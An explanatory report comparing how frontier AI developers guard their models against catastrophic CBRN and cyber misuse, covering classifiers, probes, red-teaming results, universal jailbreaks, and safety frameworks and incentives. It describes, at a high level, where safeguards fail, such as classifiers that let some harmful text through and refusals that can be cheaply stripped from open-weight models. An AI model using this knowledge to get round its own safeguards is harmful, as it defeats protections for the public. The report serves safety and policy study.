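# Uneven Safeguards against Catastrophic Misuse across Frontier AI Developers, and What They Show about Incentives

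## Misuse safeguards, their costs and the developers compared

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI model to help cause mass casualties or very large damage, mainly through major cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN, or CBRNE when a document adds explosives). The concern is that a model's advice could get someone past a step at which they would otherwise have failed, which is known as uplift. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A feasible protocol is far from a weapon, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that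 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices towards one, and released those models in 2025 with extra safeguards.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving this kind of help. Testers probe safeguards by red-teaming, or acting as an attacker would. They often measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that the model answers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, which can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain. The reason, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice, who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, needs detailed and reliable help at nearly every step.

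Sharma and colleagues give rough numbers for this, only as an illustration. Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed advice and 50% of the time with half the detail, and an attacker using a protected model gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest. Over fifty steps, the chance of finishing is about five orders of magnitude lower than with an unprotected model. The calculation unrealistically assumes that steps are independent and that laboratories can't retry them, but it shows why an imperfect safeguard can be worth having. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The work needed to find one varies between systems, and the institute attributes this mostly to how much effort each developer puts into safeguards.

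### The layers and what they cost

The innermost layer is refusal training. The developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, so this adds no computing cost to each answer, but refusals lose the developer some goodwill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, refused 3.6% of a thousand chemistry-related queries that Sharma and colleagues at the company drew from a public collection of real chats. Refusal training is also weak on its own. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts, though the test set contained only prompts that had already worked on a model without refusal training.

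The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate, usually smaller model that scores requests and answers for danger. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what is not (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model generates example conversations from this list, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier scores the answer at every token, roughly a word fragment, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

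Output classifiers score text token by token because waiting for the complete answer would leave the customer looking at an empty screen. Sharma and colleagues accepted a less accurate type of output classifier because it was simpler to run while text streams out. Users can still see some text before the classifier stops the response. In about 1.2% of the jailbreak attempts Sharma and colleagues examined, the user would already have seen harmful content by then.

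With both classifiers in place, the share of attempts blocked in the automated test rose from 14% to 95%. The computing cost of running the model rose by an estimated 23.7%, based on Anthropic's list prices and a sample of real traffic. The share of conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, but that is only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic called the increase statistically insignificant. That figure is also for a filter that covers only chemical weapons. The prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of human red-teaming covered the whole CBRN range, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. An improved version covering the same range refused about 1.74%, but the red-teamers never attacked it directly.

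The classifiers also affect some users more than the averages suggest. In chemistry-related chats, they blocked 3.4% of queries on top of those the model already refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in another standard test. The same filter is therefore a greater burden for a developer with many scientists among its customers than for one whose customers mostly want help with email.

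The red-teaming was cheap. Anthropic paid out $95,000 to a programme in which an estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours. Staff are the larger engineering cost, and the paper has about forty named authors.

Computing costs turned out to be the easiest of these to cut. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, cut them in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by monitoring the model's internal signals. As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that it normally uses once and discards. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a danger score. For a mid-sized model, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the finished system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier, which judges the request and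 answer together. The table compares the stages of the work. In it, a serious failure is a jailbreak that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions on CBRN weapons.

| System | Added computing (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
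| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, stronger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Two of the advertised gains are smaller when measured against the previous generation. The fortyfold saving in computing is relative to the compute-heavy single classifier in the second row; relative to the previous generation, it is closer to thirtyfold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in wrongful refusals by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the drop about a third. The lowest failure rate is based on a single serious failure in 198,000 attempts, so it would be unwise to rely on the ranking. The computing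 result is solid, though, and Anthropic now puts the added computing at roughly 1%.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can run a classifier over that text too. Neither Anthropic paper gives the cost of this, but it presumably rises with the length of the reasoning, because classifier costs grow with the amount of text.

Account checks are the outermost layer of safeguards. Developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, ban accounts, and open restricted capabilities only to customers whose identity and work they have verified. These checks reduce privacy and convenience. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Some outside evaluators withheld their confidential test questions because of this policy, according to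 *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Verified customers do not always get full access. When Anthropic offered support to academic laboratories, it kept biology and chemistry researchers on its less capable Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in a separate access programme for its strongest models.

Fable 5 is also the best public example of the effects of widening a developer's filters. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model usually answers it, and at launch this happened with most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because it counts sessions rather than single queries and Fable's filters also cover cyberattacks and attempts to copy the model, but the burden is plainly much heavier.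 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so the company launched with less precise ones. In August it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch the company doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A later fix for one reported jailbreak made the filters flag more harmless requests in routine coding.

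So the cost of computing is no longer a good excuse for protecting a hosted model weakly, at least for a developer that can copy or reinvent the published method. Safeguards still require skilled staff, delay launches and annoy professional customers. Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the other developers compared here and gains if the public believes that good safeguards are affordable. It has less reason to exaggerate its own customers' complaints.

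### Hosted and open-weight models

Safeguards outside the model itself depend on the developer running the computers. Customers reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can add a classifier, update it the next day and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply strip out such a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring model supplied with it, and that the developer cannot repair a weakness in copies it no longer controls. The developer can still filter the version on its own servers, but a determined attacker can use a downloaded copy instead.

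The remaining option is to build protection into the model's parameters. The most promising way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The institute sees early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the technique is in practice. A fair comparison of developers therefore has to separate the decision whether to release the weights from the decision how much to spend on protecting the models that stay on the developer's servers.

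### Model cards, frameworks and the Seoul promises

Outsiders learn about safeguards largely from two kinds of document. A model card, which some firms call a system card, reports the safety tests that a developer ran on a particular model. A frontier safety framework is a more general policy, published earlier, that ties stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability, such as real help with a biological weapon. A reader can compare the two to check whether the developer did what it said it would, provided that both exist and the card appears while the model is still new.

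Sixteen companies promised such frameworks in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted. The commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. It committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. It also agreed to publish its framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to report publicly on what its models can do, where they fall short and which uses are inappropriate.

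These promises leave companies considerable discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The framework has a deadline, but public reporting on individual models does not. The text also sets no minimum standard for any safeguard, so a company could comply with the wording while publishing a thin framework and a late model card.

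### The developers

This section compares seven developers. Anthropic makes the Claude models and offers them only in hosted form. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, most of them hosted. It screens them with a layered system that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, starts with a quick check of the topic. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the hosted Gemini models and a smaller open-weight family called Gemma. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which does business as SpaceXAI in 2026, makes the chatbot Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became a leading developer through its open-weight Llama models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its open-weight reasoning model R1. Moonshot, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and releases their weights.

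The UK government's list of the original Seoul signatories includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on it, although another Chinese developer, Zhipu, is. In December 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies with a published framework. The twelve include the five signatories compared here, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. xAI's framework was still a draft in early 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the documents.

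Five of the seven developers made the same promise in the same month, and any of them could read how Anthropic had built its filters and what the costs were. Their protection against catastrophic misuse still differs widely. What does that difference show about the pressures on them?

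## The view that uneven protection shows weak incentives

The simplest explanation is that developers have weak incentives to prevent misuse, because few of their customers are paying to protect strangers. A bank that rents a model to write software wants it to be fast, accurate and available. If somebody else uses the same model to plan a nerve-gas attack, the victims will probably be people who have never dealt with the developer, and the bank's software will still work. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. A developer that leaves out strong misuse filters loses few sales, and may even gain some, because its model will be cheaper to run and will refuse fewer legitimate requests from chemists.

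By contrast, when a hosted model goes down, customers notice within minutes and some switch, so a developer can't stay far behind its rivals on reliability for long. If customers also left over weak misuse safeguards, lagging developers would have copied the leaders, who have published much of their method. They had not done so by July 2026, when FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading hosted models. The cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). On this view, the companies that do invest must have some reason other than sales.

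### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes most of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He wrote that filters against biological weapons made up nearly 5% of the cost of running some Claude models, and that Anthropic accepted the lower margins because it thought this was right. Some rivals had similar filters and others didn't, and those that had them weren't required to keep them. He worried about a prisoner's dilemma in which companies cut costs by dropping their filters, and called this a "classic negative externalities problem" that no company could solve alone.

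The two descriptions differ in whether the companies themselves end up worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by dropping its filters whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if every company had kept its filters. That could happen if an attack with anyone's model led governments to shut down the whole industry for a year. An agreement among the companies might then be enough, because every member would gain from it. With a pure externality, the companies as a group are better off without filters and only outsiders lose, so somebody would have to force the companies to keep them. Amodei's remedies cover both cases, since he thinks voluntary industry standards may help but government action may be necessary in the end. He has a stake in this, because Anthropic already pays for filters and would gain if a law made its rivals pay too.

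Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, described two developers' reactions to jailbreaks in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on a podcast that carries advertising for Claude. When his team reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak, one developer said it was "not on our roadmap". Another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. Gleave suspects that many safeguards teams are small and that chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons never reached the top of their lists. He also thinks that companies in the same country could cheaply share refusal training data, but that nobody has much incentive to. FAR.AI attributes the gap in security to companies' choices rather than to the limits of technology.

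Weak incentives could explain an understaffed team, but so could managers not having thought much about the problem. Gleave says he is guessing about what happens inside these companies.

Other writers apply the same reasoning to the law. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers lawsuits vital but not enough on their own, because "the incentives do not line up." Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases. He sees serious problems with this power and thinks disputed judgement calls would be almost impossible to avoid, but he still prefers it to trusting companies to judge the risks and benefits of their actions accurately on the public's behalf. The same problem affects disclosure. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential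 risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

### When protection pays for the firm

The argument is easier to check as an inequality. A company that cares only about profit will pay for a safeguard if

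**(fall in incident probability × harm the firm itself would bear) + extra revenue > cost**

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safeguard costs a firm $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm to society, counting everyone's losses. The firm would lose at most $50 billion, since a company cannot pay out more than it has, and there is only a 50% chance that courts, customers and governments would hold it responsible. Its expected loss from a catastrophe is therefore at most $25 billion.

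| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $25 billion |
| Yearly value of the safeguard, before any extra revenue | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Smallest cut in risk that justifies $50 million | 0.005 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

Society gains twenty times what the safeguard costs, but the firm gets back only half of what it spends. It will invest only if the safeguard brings in more than $25 million in extra revenue. Without that revenue, the firm would skip any $50 million measure that cuts the risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, although society would want nearly all of them.

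Stronger liability would at most let the firm break even on the safeguard. If the firm were certain to take the blame, the safeguard would save it $50 million a year, which only matches the cost. Mowshowitz quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation, and the example shows why someone might want both.

The example also assumes that an attacker who fails with one model gives up, but FAR.AI expects attackers to try several. If half of the attacks that the safeguard stops succeed with a rival's model instead, the gain to society falls to $500 million a year. The firm still saves its $25 million, because the rival takes the blame for those attacks. So weak protection elsewhere reduces a safeguard's benefit to society but not its benefit to the developer.

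The firm's maximum loss matters a great deal, though, and $50 billion is low for the largest developers in late 2026. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its stock market listing that November. If the company stood to lose a tenth of that, the safeguard in the example would save it $75 million a year, and a purely selfish Anthropic would buy it. The externality therefore makes the private incentive too weak only if the firm's own stake is also small, or if its managers believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely or that nobody could trace it to their model.

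### Beliefs, hiring and fear of regulation

A company might also invest in safeguards that cost it more than they return, because its leaders care about the harm to everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he had a product to sell, which is some evidence that the concern is sincere.

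Anthropic's legal structure gives its founders room to act on such beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, through a special share with no right to profits. Outside investors would find it hard to force the founders to release a model early.

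The founders don't have to hold one back, either. Tangermann quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who notes that the founders and the trust hold the real power, so outsiders can only decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that in the filing the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so it is hard to know how much to read into that.

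Employees' beliefs can also give companies a commercial incentive to adopt safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Because skilled researchers are scarce, this gives developers a reason to adopt safeguards that doesn't depend on customers. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to fit in. Amodei calls such effects "very strong", but if they were that strong for misuse filters, the gap in protection between developers would probably be smaller by now.

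Fear of regulation is another possible motive. A company may hope that good conduct will prevent a harsh law, or that its own practices will become the model for a mild one. Regulation looked more likely by late 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections, and the leader of the new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives had named AI regulation a top priority. Gleave sees something similar in cybersecurity, where developers are working hard on safeguards and the US government is paying close attention.

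This motive is hard to separate from self-interest, because a company that already meets a standard benefits when the standard becomes compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or bending the rules to its own advantage.

### Anthropic's costly choices in 2026

Anthropic made two choices in 2026 that seem to go against its commercial interest. One was to have a weaker model answer many of the biology and chemistry requests customers sent to Claude Fable 5. When Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the system switched him to the less capable Opus.

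Gleave's own explanation is largely commercial. He expects developers to draw very wide safety margins around subjects that earn them little and to offer special access to the few customers who need more. They can't do this with cyberattacks, because harmful code looks much like the ordinary programming that brings in their revenue. If he is right, the biology filters are broad partly because developers earn so little from biology. But Anthropic also accepted more false alarms in routine coding after someone reported a jailbreak, which is harder to explain commercially.

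The other choice was to hold finished models back. In his November essay, which Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not good enough for more capable systems. He also announced a separate six-week delay in training the next model, meant to improve that model's security and alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. A pause in general release probably costs more in the short run, since the company has already paid to build the model and its rivals keep selling theirs.

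The delay can also be read as a commercial decision. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that they rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A company that has spent years telling customers, recruits and investors how careful it is would lose more than most from a disaster with its own model, so delaying a launch protects its reputation. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is more critical in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which contrasts the company's safety "branding" with what it calls a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself.

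The rise in the share price is weak evidence for any of this, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and the essay contained several announcements at once. Nolan also reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. This is a real sacrifice, since many of them would otherwise have been building models. The training delay may be a smaller sacrifice. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when doing so sets it back in the near term.

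If the commercial reading is correct, it counts against the weak-incentive view, because it would mean that investors or customers reward good safeguards, at least at a company that has built its reputation on them.

### From a gap to weak incentives

A gap in protection is evidence of weak incentives only to the extent that it is more likely under weak incentives than under strong ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that someone starts out undecided and thinks a gap is 90% likely if incentives are weak and 80% likely if they are strong. Seeing the gap should raise their confidence in weak incentives from 50% to about 53%. If they thought a gap was only 30% likely under strong incentives, their confidence should rise to 75%. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that strong incentives would have closed the gap by now.

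Uneven protection doesn't necessarily show that incentives are weak. A developer with a less capable model may not need the same filters yet, and Gleave estimates that it takes about a year of work to make safeguards reasonably robust. Incentives can also be strong for one company and weak for another. In the worked example, a firm that stood to lose $150 billion would buy the safeguard and a firm that stood to lose $50 billion would not, although both face the same courts and customers. But the size of the potential loss can't fully explain the differences, because Google has more to lose than almost any other company and its Gemini model was among the more weakly protected in FAR.AI's comparison.

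Weak incentives alone can't explain the gap either, because if no developer had a reason to invest in safeguards, all of their safeguards would be about equally bad. Something else must vary between companies, and founders' beliefs are the obvious candidate. But outsiders mostly infer those beliefs from the investments they are supposed to explain, which makes the reasoning somewhat circular. Beliefs unique to Anthropic also can't explain why OpenAI's model did just as well in the same test. Either OpenAI's leaders have similar convictions, or the company has found some commercial reason to invest.

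Differences within a single company are better evidence, because the founders and most of the technical skill are the same. FAR.AI found that both Gemini and Grok resisted attacks much better on biological weapons than on chemical ones. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Gleave for Cognitive Revolution, doubted that chemistry brought in enough revenue to explain this. Gleave replied that developers had started with biology because many of their voluntary commitments covered it, and that the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology. He still thought the developers had not tried very hard on the rest, since the test included requests that stated an intention to kill. This fits the weak-incentive view fairly well, because the companies knew how to build a safeguard and had little revenue at risk, but still left it unfinished.

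The view also implies that if buyers don't care about harm to third parties, a developer should lose very little business when its weak safeguards become public. This prediction could more easily turn out to be false than the prediction that a gap exists.

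## The view that protection follows capability

Lagging developers may have weaker safeguards because their models are less dangerous. A misuse safeguard is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. If a model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a web search would, blocking its answers doesn't lower that chance, and an expensive filter is a waste for society as well as for the firm. On this view, a developer with a mediocre model and thin filters may be acting responsibly.

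Suppose a novice with internet access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a working weapon. One developer's model leaves that chance unchanged, and another's triples it. A filter that blocked all misuse of the stronger model would prevent two of every three successful attacks by its users. The same filter on the weaker model would prevent none and would still turn away some chemists with legitimate questions.

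Models can produce impressive answers on dangerous subjects without adding much to what public tools offer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon, which develops models itself. People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans, some with a search engine and others with a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which was which. Some model-assisted plans were rated on a par with an expert's instructions, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues also cite an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which chatbots from the summer of 2023 made no statistically significant difference to teams planning biological attacks. RAND had only 15 teams, so it could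 easily have missed a real effect, and the UK AI Security Institute's result on virus protocols suggests that models can help. Still, the claim that a model adds nothing is sometimes true. Even Amodei, who has criticized DeepSeek's safeguards, did not think its early models were dangerous yet.

### How an if-then framework works

Frontier safety frameworks turn this reasoning into an if-then rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe an ideal in which developers measure both the danger and the safeguards. Once the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching one, and a developer that can't achieve this should pause.

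OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly complete example. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would have access to all of the model's knowledge. It starts with automated tests, for which it has set warning levels in advance. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound, since people tend to find better ways of using a model after its release.

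A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI can release it. The company can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. At the higher Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

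These policies require much less of models below the trigger. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed levels poses an acceptable risk by definition. A lagging developer with a weaker model can therefore cite the leaders' own policies in its defense.

### Two decisions under uncertainty in 2025

Anthropic grouped its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), ASL-3 was required for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (some training in science or engineering) in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic also had to apply ASL-3 if it had not yet established that a model was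 far enough below that threshold (*Activating ASL3 Protections*).

That month Anthropic launched two models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and gave ASL-3 protection only to Opus. The most direct evidence came from a small trial described in the models' system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, so Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet and 2.53 times for Opus. It had set 2.8 times as the most it would accept and 5 times as the point of significant additional risk. All the participants made critical errors.

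Opus 4 was thus within the acceptable range, but too close to its limit for Anthropic to rule out the danger. Its results were more worrying on two long virology tasks, for which a score under 50% would have cleared a model and a score over 80% would have pointed to ASL-3. With five attempts at each, Opus scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet scored 55% and 63.5%, in the range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic concluded from its evidence as a whole that Sonnet was still below the threshold, though another company could have interpreted the same scores differently.

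For Opus 4, the decision meant real-time classifiers (at first only for biological weapons), monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who reported universal jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need all these protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code. Three months earlier, the company had written in its framework that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology, even without safeguards. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classes the system as High in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

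The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert's 42%. On a test of practical know-how, it exceeded the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile but did not exceed the 80% that experts reached by consensus. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four of them, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Outside experts also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. In cyberattack tests the system performed about as well as o3 and stayed below High, so the framework did not require the same level of protection against cyberattacks.

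OpenAI has continued to work this way. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 system card, covers the company's first Instant model to be High in both biology and cybersecurity, with matching safeguards. After later test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

Both companies invested in safeguards before they had proof of danger, which is some evidence against the view that developers have no reason to do so. But they also chose the tests and judged the results. A developer that tests very little will rarely find a reason to add filters, so its claim that its models didn't need safeguards is only as reliable as its testing. Even the leaders' testing had gaps. For its 2025 models, Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes, while OpenAI used biology results as a stand-in for chemistry.

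### The triggers compared

| Developer | Trigger for stronger safeguards | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help to people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and stronger security for the parameters |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with 2021 tools | Safeguards that reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release, and stronger security |
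| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | A safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and internal approval before external release |
| xAI, August 2025 | No capability level for biology and chemistry | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |

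Google DeepMind also has a lower trigger, for CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Reaching it requires an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, approves of this addition but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement.

xAI started out with something closer to a capability trigger. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave 15% as an example of a possible threshold on a virology test on which experts averaged 22.1%. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, still lists the test but attaches no score to it. The numerical limit applies to the safeguard instead. This has one advantage, since the filters are needed from the start and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous first. The drawback is that the limit stays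 the same as the model improves, and answering 1 restricted query in 20 matters much more when the answers are as good as an expert's.

On cyberattacks, however, xAI reasoned in August 2025 as the capability view suggests. Outside assessments had rated its models below a human professional, so it relied on basic refusals. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June, the company accepts that frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks, and it lists filters and monitoring alongside refusal training. Its stated protections thus rose with capability. To release a model, xAI must find the risks "acceptable", a standard that gives it a lot of discretion.

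Vague wording is common throughout the industry. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks and gave each less than 25% for how well it defined the amount of risk the company would tolerate. With wording this vague, two honest developers with identical models could disagree about whether they had crossed a threshold.

### When a similar model is already available

A related argument defends the release of open weights. An attacker needs only one capable model. If an equally capable model without working safeguards is already available, releasing another adds very little to what the attacker can do, however dangerous both models are. Even *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a harshly critical post on the blog AI Lab Watch, grants that a developer need only keep its model from giving attackers more help than they could get from open-weight, weakly protected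 or stolen models.

Two of the leaders have written versions of this argument into their policies. Google DeepMind allows itself to count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to accept more risk from its own model, and to accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the model's parameters outweigh the risks. Google has an interest in allowing such releases because it publishes open-weight models. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but under stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, find that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

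Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Two developers with poor filters could each cite the other as the reason not to improve. The comparison is especially risky for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. A developer that releases the first model at a new level of danger cannot use this argument to excuse the release.

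The best reply is that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution minor, but by the end the chance is about 2.6 times what it was. OpenAI gave this as a reason for classing ChatGPT agent as High. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and several minor improvements could together carry a model across it. Anthropic had a similar worry about "frog-boiling". Opus 4 scored about the same as its predecessor on one biology test, but Anthropic declined to treat the result as strong evidence of safety.

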